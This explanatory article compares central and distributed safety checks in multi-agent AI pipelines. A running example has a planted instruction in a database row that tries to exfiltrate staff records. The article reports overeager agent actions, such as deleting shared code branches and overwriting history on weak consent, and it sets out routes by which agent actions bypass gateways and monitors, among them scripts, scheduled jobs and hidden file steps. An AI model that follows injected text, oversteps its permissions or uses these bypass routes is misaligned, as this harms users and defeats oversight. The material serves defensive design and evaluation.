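# Centralized versus distributed safety checks in compound AI pipelines

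## What is a compound AI pipeline, and where can a check sit in it?

A compound AI pipeline is a software system that chains several calls to AI models, along with tools and data sources, to do one task. One model's output becomes the next one's input. Harmful text can enter at almost any step, so builders add checks, often called guardrails, which are automatic tests that can allow, flag, change or block what passes through them. A central check is a single checkpoint or service that all the traffic to be screened must pass through. Distributed checks are separate tests at individual model calls, tools, messages or agents. The choice between them, or the mix of both, affects which attacks succeed, how much harmless work the system stops by mistake, and what it costs to run.

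The term "compound AI system" dates from February 2024, when Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues argued in *The shift from models to compound AI systems* that the best results in AI increasingly came from systems with several components. They define it as any system that handles AI tasks with multiple interacting components, such as repeated model calls, retrievers (programs that look up relevant documents) or external tools. They distinguish this from a bare model, which is a statistical object that predicts the next piece of text. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives nearly the same definition in *AI System to Model Innovation*, where a system is at least one AI model plus components that manipulate data in ways the model did not learn.

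### The parts of a pipeline

A language model with no tools can only write text. It can list the steps of a task, but the user has to open the calendar, run the job and send the email (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). A tool is a program that the model can call by writing a request in a set format, which the surrounding software then executes. An agent is a model that calls a tool, reads the result and chooses the next action, repeating this loop until the task is done.

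Builders often split larger jobs among several agents. An orchestrator is the agent that divides the task and assigns the parts to subagents. A handoff is the passing of a task or a result from one agent to another. Many systems also have a memory, where agents leave notes for later steps or sessions. Tool results, messages between agents and memory entries are all intermediate output, meaning text that arises inside the pipeline and that a later model reads, usually without the user seeing it.

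Agents and tools come from different makers, so Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024 as a standard way to connect AI applications to outside systems. The MCP specification (2025) defines three roles. The host is the application that contains the model, the client is a connector inside the host, and the server offers data or tools. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million downloads a month of the protocol's development kits, a fourfold rise within the year. MCP helps with checking because all messages share a common format. A gateway, meaning a proxy between applications and the models or tools they call, can therefore read the traffic to many different tools without special code for each one.

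### One request from start to finish

*MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues, 2026), an Oracle paper on checks for multi-agent systems, gives an example of how these parts fit together. A user asks for department-level statistics and for a summary to be emailed to a named person. An orchestrator assigns retrieval to a database agent with a query tool and delivery to a mail agent with a sending tool. One of the database results contains a malicious instruction.

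Some details of this example are invented. The statistics are average salaries, and the recipient is Maria Lopez, the head of planning. The instruction, in a free-text comments field in one row, is to attach the full staff records and copy the email to an outside address. Italics mark the places where a check could sit in the run below.

1. The request arrives as *user input*. A check here reads what the user typed, which in this run is harmless.
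2. The orchestrator's model plans the work. Each *model call* sends a prompt out and brings a reply back, and a check can read either one. The same place recurs whenever any agent in the pipeline calls its model.
3. The database agent issues a *tool call*, in this case a query. A check can compare the query with the task: averages by department need no names or comments.
4. The database sends back rows, the *tool result*. This is where the planted instruction enters the pipeline. A check between the database and the agent's model would read it before any model does.
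5. The database agent reports to the orchestrator, which briefs the mail agent. These are *messages between agents*. If the database agent obeyed the planted text, or only repeated it, the message may carry it onward in new words.
6. The orchestrator saves a note on the recipients and the format, for next month's report. A check on this *memory write* has to consider a reader that does not exist yet, namely whichever agent opens the note in a month.
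7. The mail agent makes a tool call of its own and the email leaves. The orchestrator then tells the user that the summary has gone out, and that reply is the *final output*.

Kachuee and colleagues also list tool registration, which happens before any request arrives, as a point where a check can sit. Models read a tool's description, so it can contain an instruction, just as a database row can.

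Since an agent picks its own steps, nobody knows in advance whether the database agent will run one query or ten. Builders therefore attach checks to types of event rather than numbered steps. In MAS-Guard, an event has a type, sender, receiver, content and visible context, and each check specifies which types it applies to. The check system receives the event, the events before it and the owner's policy. It returns a judgement on whether the event violates the policy, and an action to take.

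The builder may not have access to all of these places. Kachuee and colleagues call an agent instrumentable if the software that runs it has hooks where outside code can inspect an event and stop it before it takes effect. Agents built with OpenAI's or Google's development kits qualify. With an opaque agent, such as another company's service, the builder can see only the messages that go in and come out. If the mail agent belonged to an outside vendor, the builder could read the briefing it received and the reply it gave, but might not be able to inspect the email before it was sent.

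### How a check works, and how it errs

The planted row is a case of prompt injection, text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. The injection is direct when the attacker types it in as the user, and indirect when it arrives through data the model reads. It can work because a language model receives both instructions and data as text, with no reliable boundary between them. Messages between agents combine the two by design. Kachuee and colleagues point out that such a message is both task data and a control signal. Researchers usually measure the danger by the attack success rate, the share of attempts in a test that achieve the attacker's goal.

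The simplest check is a fixed rule in code. A rule could reject any email whose recipient differs from the address the user gave, or bar the database agent from contacting the mail service directly. Rules are fast and consistent, but each one tests only the conditions its author thought to specify. A classifier is a model trained to score text, for example on how likely it is to contain an injection, and it raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. A judging model is a general language model that reads the event under written instructions and returns a verdict, often with a reason.

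A test run in an education setting shows why builders want checks that respond to a message's meaning. A quiz task for one student grew into a request for the individual records of all students. MAS-Guard's coded rules allowed the request because its route and format were valid, and a model-based check inside the agent also allowed it. Another check compared the message with the written description of the agent's role and blocked it.

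Every check that interprets text makes two kinds of error. Its miss rate is the share of harmful cases it lets through, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases it blocks. A stricter threshold lowers the miss rate but raises the false-alarm rate. When attacks are rare, most alarms can be false even if the false-alarm rate is low. Suppose a pipeline handles 10,000 tool results and 10 of them contain an injection. A classifier with a miss rate of 10% and a false-alarm rate of 1% catches nine of the ten but also stops about 100 harmless results, so only about one alarm in twelve is real.

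A system that blocked everything would have an attack success rate of zero, so tests of safety checks also need to measure task success on harmless cases. Kachuee and colleagues aim for the lowest attack success rate that keeps this task success above a floor, defined as the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the same system's task success with no checks. This floor is reasonable, but it is easier to meet when a test has few harmless cases, because the interval is wider.

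A check can return verdicts between allowing and blocking. MAS-Guard can send feedback to the agent so that the agent corrects itself, or pause and ask the user to confirm. When several checks disagree about one event, the strictest verdict applies.

### Where the verdict is decided and where it takes effect

People who call a set of checks "central" or "distributed" often conflate where a decision is made with where it is enforced. *Zero Trust Architecture*, a 2020 network security guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes a policy decision point, which evaluates a request against the policy, from a policy enforcement point, which opens or closes the connection accordingly. One product can do both jobs, or separate products can.

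NIST's guide uses an airport to explain why a check's position matters. Passengers go through one security checkpoint, and everyone in the boarding area beyond it counts as trusted. The checkpoint cannot apply further policy past that point. NIST advises keeping the trusted area small by moving policy decisions and enforcement closer to whatever needs protection.

Applied to the salary request, the two choices give four arrangements.

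| | Enforced at one point | Enforced at many points |
|---|---|---|
| **Decided in one place** | A gateway in front of the database and the mail service judges each call and blocks the bad ones itself. | Hooks at every agent and tool send each event to one policy service and carry out its answer. |
| **Decided in many places** | Each agent's own check attaches a verdict to its messages, and only the gateway in front of the mail service acts on them. | Each agent and tool has its own check, which judges and blocks on the spot. |

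The arrangement with many hooks and one policy service counts as a central check, because one service checks all the traffic. It is the easiest arrangement to mislabel, since an engineer who looks at the hooks will call it distributed. It also has the weakness of a central check. If the service stops responding, every hook has to act without a verdict, either letting the traffic through (failing open) or stopping it (failing closed). MAS-Guard's implementation fails open when a check exceeds an optional time limit.

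A check can also make a decision without enforcing it. In shadow mode, MAS-Guard logs the verdict it would have applied but lets the event through, so an owner can count false alarms before they interrupt users.

One owner can write a single policy for the whole pipeline even if every agent evaluates and enforces it locally. Network security had reached roughly this compromise by the end of the 1990s.

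### The same dispute in computer security

In 1972 advisers to the US Air Force proposed the reference monitor as a way to let users with different security clearances share one computer. This mechanism checks every attempt by a program to reach data, devices or other programs against a list of what the program's user may do. It had to be tamper-proof, run every time, and be small enough to analyze and test completely.

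Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, proposed complete mediation, the principle that a system should check every access to every object for authority. They were wary of reusing earlier verdicts to save time, since a user's authority can change in between. Another of their principles, least common mechanism, is to minimise the machinery that all users share and depend on, partly so that each user can avoid harm from a mistake in it. A single checkpoint for a whole pipeline supports complete mediation but is in tension with least common mechanism. Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, counted complete mediation among the principles that had "failed to thrive" in practice, while least privilege, the rule that a program gets only the permissions its job requires, had become a staple.

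The closest precedent is the firewall. A conventional firewall sits at the entrance to a network and treats everyone inside as trusted. In *Distributed Firewalls*, Bellovin (1999) observed that this assumption was failing as employees connected from home and encryption hid traffic from the firewall. He proposed writing one policy centrally and sending it to every machine, which would then use it to accept or reject connections.

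In Bellovin's email example, a conventional firewall admits outside mail only to a designated gateway machine, but inside the network any machine may contact any other's mail program. Under Bellovin's scheme, every machine accepts mail connections only from the gateway, which it identifies by a cryptographic certificate. An attacker who has taken over one internal machine then cannot use it to exploit mail bugs on the rest. In the table above, this is local decision with local enforcement. Bellovin also describes a variant in which a machine queries a central server about whether to permit a communication, which makes the decision central again but keeps enforcement local.

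Bellovin gave two further reasons for checking at each machine. No single chokepoint can slow the whole network or cut it off, and a machine has context that a firewall lacks, such as whether an incoming packet is a reply to a request the machine sent. He acknowledged that detecting intrusions gets somewhat harder, because every machine has to report what it detects to a central place, and that a user might edit the policy file on their own computer. He did not think the second problem was specific to his design, since an uncooperative insider can get around a conventional firewall too. The corresponding worry in an AI pipeline is that an agent may be able to alter its own check.

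In a 2020 guide, NIST described the older practice as enforcement at large "choke points", which organisations chose because they gave the most effect for the effort. NIST recommends moving away from them, but expects most organisations to use both approaches for some time.

The analogy with AI pipelines is limited. A reference monitor looks up permissions in a table, so its answer is correct if the table is. A check for injected instructions has to infer an attacker's purpose from wording, so it can miss an attack even in a pipeline that checks every event. A judging model also falls short of the standard the Air Force's advisers set in 1972, because nobody can test a large language model completely and the text it inspects may contain instructions aimed at it. A fixed rule that the email may go only to Maria Lopez comes much closer to that standard.

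## Where do current agent products place their checks?

Documents published by OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic show that their agent products run checks at quite different points. OpenAI's Agents SDK, a kit for building agents, runs checks at the start and end of a run and lets the builder add others to individual tools. Microsoft's Foundry, a cloud service for building and running agents, offers checks at four fixed points around an agent. Microsoft has also published a separate specification with eight points for agents on any framework. Anthropic's auto mode, a feature of its coding agent Claude Code, screens the text that tools return and checks the riskier actions before they run.

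The table applies these designs to the salary request, in which an orchestrator, a database agent and a mail agent share a task and one database row contains a planted instruction. Few people would use Claude Code for that job, so the last column extends auto mode's rules to the request by analogy. In the Agent Control Specification column, "yes" means the specification defines a point for a check there, but the builder still has to write the policy.

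| Place in the salary request | OpenAI Agents SDK | Microsoft Foundry | Agent Control Specification | Claude Code auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's request | Yes, at the first agent | Yes | Yes | No |
| Each model's prompt and reply | No | No | Yes | No |
| Database query and returned rows | If the builder attaches a check to the tool | If the tool supports scanning | Yes | Yes, with a different check for each |
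| Messages between agents | No | No | As part of the next model call | Yes, at both ends of a handoff |
| Note saved to memory | If a checked tool saves it | If a supported tool saves it | If a tool saves it | Depends on where the agent stores it |
| Sending the email | If the builder attaches a check to the tool | If the tool supports scanning | Yes | Yes |
| Final reply to the user | Yes, at the last agent | Yes | Yes | No |

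### OpenAI's Agents SDK

According to OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, an input guardrail runs only for the first agent in the chain, and an output guardrail runs only for the agent that produces the final output. In the salary request, the orchestrator is both the first and the final agent. Its input guardrail would check a harmless request. Its output guardrail would check the message telling the user the summary has gone out, after the mail agent has sent the email. Neither would check the planted row, the database agent's report or the mail agent's briefing.

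OpenAI's *Guardrails* explains that builders configure these guardrails on a particular agent because different agents often need different ones. Which output guardrail runs therefore depends on which agent writes the final reply. If the orchestrator hands the whole conversation to the mail agent, and the mail agent replies to the user, the orchestrator's output guardrail never runs. To be safe, the builder would need an output guardrail on every agent that might write the final reply.

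A tool guardrail is attached to a tool and runs on every call to it. It can check the arguments before the tool runs and the result afterwards, then let the call or result through, substitute a rejection message or stop the run. It could withhold the planted row on the query tool before any model reads it, and reject an unexpected recipient on the sending tool. But OpenAI provides these guardrails only for function tools, which the builder defines in code. They do not cover tools that OpenAI hosts, or the built-in tools for operating a computer, running shell commands and applying changes to files. A builder who gave the database agent a shell instead of a query function would lose the check on the planted row without getting an error message.

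By default, an input guardrail starts together with the agent it protects. This saves time, but the model may already have run tools when the guardrail detects a problem. Builders can make the guardrail finish before the agent starts, and the default seems hard to justify for an agent that can send email.

For pipelines with an orchestrator, OpenAI advises builders not to rely on input and output guardrails alone: "Put validation next to the tool that creates the side effect." This works well for the salary request, because the planted instruction could reach the mail agent through a report, a briefing or an old memory note, but the data leaves only when some agent calls the sending tool. The builder also has to give the check at that tool the user's original request, because the address in the tool call does not show whom the user named as recipient.

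The kit can also pause a run until a person approves a tool call. This works even for tools behind a handoff or inside a nested agent, so approval can cover calls that input and output guardrails do not. For authorised security testing, where an agent attacks systems with their owner's permission, OpenAI recommends a stricter check by a separate reviewer. The reviewer should receive the exact action and only the context needed to judge it, compare the target and arguments with a written scope, and block the action if the review times out. Builders have to add this check themselves, because applications made with the kit do not inherit Auto-review, the automatic reviewer in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex.

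### Microsoft's Foundry and Agent Control Specification

Foundry's four intervention points are the user's input, the agent's proposed tool call, the tool's response and the final output. In June 2026 Microsoft still labelled both the two tool points and agent guardrails as a whole as previews, meaning that customers could try them before general release. In November Microsoft's *Your Agents Are Running. But Are They Safe and Compliant?* presented guardrails and agent controls as part of the Microsoft Foundry Safety package.

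The tool response is the first point where a check could stop the attack on the salary request. A classifier scans everything the database returns before the agent adds it to its memory. If the classifier detects an injection, the agent stops immediately. A detection on a proposed tool call also stops the agent until the user sends another message. Microsoft estimates that each intervention point adds 50 to 100 milliseconds.

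Stopping the agent is a safe response to a real attack, but a false alarm interrupts legitimate work. A single employee comment that reads like an instruction could end the whole salary report. Foundry has a setting that only records a detection, but the June documentation lists it as available for models, not agents.

Tool traffic can go unscanned for two reasons, even when the builder has switched the checks on or believes that someone else has. First, the controls work only on tools that support scanning. As of April 2026, Microsoft listed eight such tools, including Azure AI Search, SharePoint and Bing connections, but not tools reached through MCP. Second, an agent's guardrail completely overrides the guardrail of its underlying model. In Microsoft's example, an agent's guardrail checks for violent content only in the user's input and the final output. Nothing then scans the agent's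 tool calls or tool responses for violence, and the model's strictness setting no longer applies to the input and output either. A developer who customises an agent can therefore override the settings a security team chose for the model.

Foundry's guardrails cover only agents built in Microsoft's own agent service. On 2 June 2026, Microsoft's *Build agents you can trust across any framework* (2026) announced the Agent Control Specification, an attempt at a common standard for all other agents. The announcement lists five checkpoints: input, model, state, tool execution and output. The specification's technical description lists eight: agent startup, input, before and after each model call, before and after each tool call, output, and agent shutdown. The longer list has no separate checkpoint for state, so a memory write gets its own check only if the agent writes to memory through a tool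 call.

At each point, the host (the software that runs the agent) passes on a snapshot of the current situation. Any classifiers or judging models the builder has configured add their findings as evidence. A policy engine, a program that applies written rules to structured data, then returns one of four verdicts: allow, warn, deny or escalate. The host carries out the verdict and can also remove sensitive text. If the policy, evidence or verdict fails to process, the specification calls for failing closed.

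In Microsoft's worked example, which is similar to the salary request, an email agent must not write to anyone outside the organisation. A rule that runs before every tool call checks the recipient's address and denies external ones. A Python program and a Node program load the same policy file and get the same result. In the salary request, this rule would block the copy to the outside address even if every model in the pipeline had followed the planted text. It would not stop staff records from being sent to the wrong person inside the organisation.

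This is close to Bellovin's firewall scheme, which enforces one written policy at many places. It depends heavily on the snapshot, because the policy engine keeps no record of earlier evaluations. Microsoft points out that a credential for the messaging service Slack may be harmless when an agent posts a meeting summary but dangerous once the agent has read a confidential document. A policy can reflect that difference only if the host records the earlier reading and includes it in the snapshot.

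Some of the eight points are easier to protect than others. Posta explains in *MCP Guardrails with AARM and Microsoft Agent Governance Toolkit* that a gateway on the network can cover the four points around model calls and tool calls. Code inside the agent can cover startup, input, output and shutdown, but Posta regards the agent as an untrusted place to enforce policy. Posta was writing for the developers of a gateway, who have an interest in that conclusion, but the same concern arises whenever an agent might alter its own check.

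### Anthropic's auto mode

Claude Code used to ask the user before it ran commands or changed files. In March 2026 Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these requests, and that people who approve so many tend to stop paying close attention. Auto mode uses automatic checks to decide most of these requests instead of asking the user.

Anthropic names four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous. It may be overeager, for example by using a credential it happened to find. It may misjudge how much an action affects. It may follow an injected instruction. Or it may pursue a goal of its own, though Anthropic said it was not seeing this in practice at the time. The company tuned its classifier to catch overeager actions and misjudgments because it had examples of both from internal use. In one case, an agent asked to "clean up old branches"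 had begun deleting shared copies of code on a remote server.

A probe first scans what the agent reads, including files, web pages, shell output and responses from outside tools. If the text looks like an attempt to hijack the agent, the probe still lets it through but adds a warning to treat it as suspect and return to the user's request. In the salary request, the database agent's model would read the planted row with this warning attached, whereas Foundry would have stopped the agent. With the milder response, a false alarm does little harm, but the outcome depends partly on the model that the attacker is trying to mislead.

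Actions fall into three tiers:

1. Tools that cannot change anything, such as file reading and text search, run without further checks. So do actions that the user has approved in advance, except under very broad rules. Claude Code suspends a rule that would permit any shell command or any Python program, for example, since the classifier would otherwise never receive the most dangerous commands.
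2. Changes to files inside the project folder also run without the classifier. Developers can review and reverse them with version control.
3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests, outside tools, changes to files elsewhere and the launch of subagents.

Sorting actions by their potential for damage saves work. MAS-Guard, by Kachuee and colleagues, similarly lets checks skip trusted cases to avoid unnecessary model calls. But sorting actions this way could delay the check on the memory step of the salary request. If the orchestrator stored its note as a file in the project folder, the write would fall into the second tier and skip the classifier. The probe could not flag the note until a month later, when an agent read the file.

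The classifier works in two stages. Stage one gives a single yes or no and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. Stage two runs only if stage one flags the action, and it examines the same material but reasons before it answers. The two prompts are identical apart from the final instruction, so the system can reuse most of the computation from stage one.

In the March design, both stages receive only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's prose so that claims in it, such as that the user had implicitly agreed, cannot influence the classifier. It removes tool results because hostile text usually arrives in them. The classifier rarely needs either. For example, if the user asked for averages to go to Maria Lopez and the mail agent tries to send staff records to an outside address, the mismatch is visible without the planted row.

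The classifier does not see the agent's prose or the tool results, so if an agent cancels a job whose number the user never mentioned, the classifier cannot tell whether the number came from a database or the agent made it up. However, adding both inputs worsened performance on Anthropic's test of overeager actions. Tool calls alone gave the lowest miss rate, but without the user's messages the classifier blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

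Handoffs complicate this design because a subagent's instructions come from another agent. Inside the mail agent, the orchestrator's briefing takes the place of the user's message. If the briefing names the outside address, sending the records there looks authorised. Auto mode therefore runs the classifier when the orchestrator delegates the task. At that point the classifier can still detect that the orchestrator, not the user, chose the address, and the delegation can be refused.

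The second check comes when the subagent returns its results. The classifier reviews everything the subagent did, in case the subagent read an injection while working on a legitimate task. If the review raises an alarm, the orchestrator receives the results with a security warning at the top. This check might miss the attack in the salary request. If the database agent ran one proper query and then repeated the planted text in its report, its actions would all look legitimate. The attack would then be easier to catch when the orchestrator delegates to the mail agent.

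When the classifier blocks an action, Claude Code tells the agent why and asks it to find a safer way without trying to get around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks the user how to proceed, or shuts down if there is no user to ask.

### How often the classifier errs

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions: ordinary tool calls by its own employees, overeager actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards, and artificial attempts to send data to unauthorised places, many of them disguised.

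| Test set | Number of actions | Error measured | After stage one | Whole pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real tool calls | 10,000 | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions | 52 | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic data theft | 1,000 | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

Stage two removes about 810 of the 850 false alarms that stage one raises in 10,000 calls. It also releases some dangerous actions that stage one had caught, including about 39 of the 1,000 attempted thefts. That is probably a good trade for a coding assistant, whose users might otherwise switch the checks off. The trade would look worse for an agent with access to salary records. The remaining false alarms, about 0.4% of calls, also add up over a long session, though in auto mode each one usually leads only to a retry.

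The 17% figure is both the most worrying and the least precise. It reflects about nine misses in 52 actions, so a 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger correctly but then accepted weak evidence of consent. In one case, a user had said "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed code change, and the classifier took this as permission to overwrite the code's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

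### After auto mode became the default

On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans. The evidence for the decision in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) includes a study in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks while the researchers replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused the command 13.6% of the time, and only about 5% of the time after 50 or more earlier requests. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers had nothing of their own at stake in the test environment, so they may have been less careful than usual, but the gap is very large.

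Anthropic also had Apollo Research, an AI safety company, insert artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Much of the improvement came from giving the classifier context beyond user messages and tool calls, such as whether a code repository is public. Anthropic has also added a category of actions that the classifier should never approve, even when the user asks, including sending secrets to outside destinations.

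Anthropic commissioned another company, Trajectory Labs, to test for prompt injection. It ran 72 indirect injection scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. For a new scenario of the same kind, this supports an upper limit of about 4% on the true success rate, with 95% confidence. Treating all 720 attempts as independent would lower the limit to about 0.4%, but that is less defensible because they were repeats of 72 scenarios.

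The test shows little about how much auto mode itself contributes, because attacks on the same generation of Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average even with the permission checks switched off. That is about two successes in 2,160 attempts, if the average covers those three models. Almost all the resistance therefore came from the models. The effect of a separate reviewer is easier to see in the results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Codex's Auto-review. Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against an older Claude model and did not adapt them to any of the systems it tested. OpenAI has since updated Auto-review.

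Less than two weeks after the change, the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who publishes as wunderwuzzi (2026), got a very different result with an attack that he did adapt to the target. In *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, he asked Claude Code to summarise a web page that he controlled, and the session ended with his code running on the user's machine. He reported success rates of 60% to 80% for Opus 5 in auto mode. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* gives the counts as three of five, three of five and four of five. Fifteen runs are too few to give a reliable rate, but they show that the zero in the commissioned test does not extend to every attack that begins with a web page.

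The attack also fell partly outside what the probe and the classifier are designed to detect. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI security, first called it prompt injection, then accepted a reader's correction that the model never followed malicious instructions from the website. The danger came from the agent's working environment. A probe for hijacking instructions has little to detect in such a case, and each action can look like a reasonable step towards the summary the user requested.

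*Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic told Rehberger the behaviour was working as designed. Rehberger, who writes as wunderwuzzi, concluded that auto mode does not replace running an agent in an isolated environment and monitoring it. Anthropic concedes that auto mode does not eliminate risk, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. It has nonetheless continued the rollout. By December 2026, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, auto mode was the built-in starting mode for interactive terminal sessions in current versions of Claude Code on every plan. Users can still write rules that block particular tools, and those rules apply in every mode without going through a classifier.

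## What does a single checkpoint fail to see?

A single checkpoint misses actions that an agent can carry out by another route, and information in messages or memory that the checkpoint doesn't read. Suppose the system handling the salary request has one gateway, which checks every call to the email tool. If the database agent can also run code, it could use a short script to send the staff records to an outside address without calling that tool, so the gateway would miss the transfer. A check on the final reply would miss a different problem. The database agent might send every employee's salary to the orchestrator, and the check wouldn't detect this if the reply mentioned only averages.

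### Actions that take another route

*guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari, 2026) lists 15 paths by which an agent's decision can become an effect. Three lead to tool servers, over HTTP, stdio (the input and output streams that connect two programs on one machine) or another local channel. An agent can also run a tool inside its own process, start a subprocess, open a network connection or delegate to another agent. Some paths are easier to forget, such as scheduling a job to run later.

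The study compares eight setups, starting with one that has no check. Some put the check in a gateway, and others put it in the harness, the software that runs the agent's loop and carries out its tool calls. The last puts it in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which programs must go through to open a file, start a process or use the network.

An action counts as checked if a control evaluated it, and bypassed if it took effect without evaluation. It counts as prevented if something other than the policy stopped it, such as a network rule that blocks all unapproved connections. The table shows the number of outcomes of each kind that Toyoda and colleagues derived by analysing each design. "Conditional" means the outcome depends on how the builder sets up the system.

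| Placement of the check | What it can read | Paths checked | Conditional or prevented | Bypassed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | Nothing | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Gateway for HTTP tool servers | Contents of the tool calls it forwards | 1 | 3 | 11 |
| Same gateway, other network traffic blocked | As above | 1 | 5 | 9 |
| Same again, with all tool servers behind the gateway | As above | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Harness's own permission system | Tool name, arguments and session context | 5 | 1 | 9 |
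| Permission system plus gateway for HTTP tool servers | Everything those two can read | 5 | 1 | 9 |
| Policy engine inside the agent's process | Argument values | 5 | 1 | 9 |
| Kernel | File paths, network addresses and process history | 13 | 1 | 1 |

A plain gateway is sure to check only calls to HTTP tool servers. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) profiled 341 programs that connect to tools through MCP and found that 38% used stdio, which does not go over HTTP. That figure is more than a year old and counts programs, not calls, but it suggests that an HTTP gateway can miss much of the tool traffic even when there is no attacker.

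Five paths bypass every placement below the kernel:

- direct operations outside any tool call, such as writing a file
- traffic routed through another program on the same machine
- jobs handed to a scheduler or system service
- processes running in the background
- requests that a tool server sends back to the agent

A scheduled job may run after the agent that created it has finished, and the scheduler opens the connection rather than the agent. Multi-agent pipelines constantly delegate work to other agents, but a checkpoint placed anywhere below the kernel covers that delegation only conditionally.

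Toyoda and colleagues then ran the designs with real products. They replayed the same 15 actions through a harness called Pi, with no live model, so every run was identical. A separate sensor in the kernel recorded what happened, so they could detect a miss even if it didn't appear in the product's own log. For the gateways, they mainly used the enforcement module of Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit. Microsoft describes the toolkit as application-layer middleware that keeps an audit trail of actions, not of outcomes.

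With the harness's permission system and the gateway both running, the controls evaluated all seven tool calls. The other eight actions took effect unchecked in every run. They included file writes, new processes, direct network connections and access to credentials.

The kernel result was much weaker than the 13 paths in the table suggest. Toyoda and colleagues used the tool ActPlane (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, *ActPlane*, 2026). It allowed six actions after evaluation, stopped one and missed eight, which were all seven tool calls and one network message of a type its hooks do not cover. A check placed in the kernel covers only the operations that have a hook. ActPlane also failed to load on two other kernel versions that Toyoda and colleagues tried.

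The 15 actions in these runs exercised only four of the 15 paths, so the rest of the table, including every conditional outcome, depends on analysis alone. "Checked" also doesn't mean that the control judged the action correctly, and a gateway that allows everything would score as well as one with excellent rules. Nobody attacked the system during the runs, so the study measures which paths have a check, not how well the checks work.

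### Does a second placement add coverage?

Toyoda and colleagues conclude that combining placements below the kernel gives a check more to read but does not extend its coverage. This is true of the five paths that bypass all of those placements, but as a general claim it conflicts with their own table.

Adding the harness's permission system to a plain gateway raises the number of checked paths from one to five. Adding a gateway to the permission system also helps, though the gain is less certain. Under some conditions, the gateway can check tool calls wrapped inside other calls and protocol operations other than tool calls, neither of which the permission system checks. Blocking network traffic that doesn't go through the gateway also prevents direct connections, which the permission system doesn't catch.

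The table has no row for the permission system combined with the strictest gateway. Taking the better of their two outcomes for each path gives five paths checked, five conditional or prevented, and five bypassed, compared with nine bypassed under the permission system alone. The table's only combined row uses the plain gateway. It lists wrapped calls and non-tool operations as bypassed, although that gateway alone reaches them conditionally. This looks like an inconsistency, and none of the runs tested those paths.

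The measured results better support combining the harness with the kernel. The permission system evaluated the seven tool calls, and ActPlane evaluated seven of the eight remaining actions, so together they would have covered 14 of 15. The fifteenth was a direct network message, which the blocking rule prevented in the gateway runs. This total adds counts from separate runs and is not a test of the combination, but it fits the study's recommendation to combine checks at different layers.

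### Coverage against understanding

A check at the kernel covers the most paths but has the least information. When the mail agent sends the summary, a check at the gateway can read the recipient and the text. A check in the harness can also read the session, so it can compare the recipient with the name the user gave. The kernel records the same event as a process opening a connection to a mail server, so an email to Maria Lopez and a copy to an outsider may look identical. Kernel records also mix the agent's operations with those of unrelated programs on the same machine.

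*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a specification for systems that check agents' actions, treats kernel monitoring as a backstop for this reason. Kernel monitoring can enforce unconditional bans, such as never contacting a certain address, but it cannot determine whether an action serves the user's request. The specification bars vendors from claiming compliance based on kernel monitoring alone.

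Zheng and colleagues estimated how often that missing context matters. They collected the instruction files that 64 popular software projects give to coding agents and extracted 1,361 rules. About 83% of the rules (1,127) concerned something that software could in principle observe, such as a command or the contents of a file. Only 26.4% of those spelled out everything needed to enforce them, and the rest depended on the project or the current task. For example, a kernel can't enforce "Run the full test suite before committing" until someone specifies which command runs the tests.

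Checks on tool calls have the opposite problem. In a second experiment in the same paper, Zheng and colleagues chose 38 rules and had an agent break each one in three ways: directly through a tool call, by writing a script and then running it, and by hiding the forbidden step in a file that appeared harmless. The three tool-level controls were a language model that judged each call, a set of text patterns, and FIDES, which tracks how data flows between tools. They detected 34% to 40% of the violations, while ActPlane detected 77.2%. The tool-level controls detected almost none of the hidden violations.

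This qualifies one of the outcomes in guardscope, which lists subprocesses as checked by the harness. The harness may well evaluate the command that starts a script, but if that command is "run the build" and the forbidden step is three files deep, the evaluation is unlikely to detect it.

The comparison somewhat favours the kernel, because Zheng and colleagues built ActPlane and drew the 38 rules only from those an operating system can enforce, about 45% of all the rules they found. ActPlane also interfered wrongly in 18 of 76 harmless runs, which is a high rate but lower than that of the other three controls, which did so in 24 to 28.

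A separate test on 361 office and personal-assistant tasks shows the limits of checking from the kernel. Without ActPlane, the agent did something unsafe in 106 of them. ActPlane stopped 78 of these and missed 28. In the cases it missed, the harm was in the wording of a chat message, the contents of a file, or a change made inside another service, such as a database. A check that reads only file paths and network addresses cannot recognise the first two.

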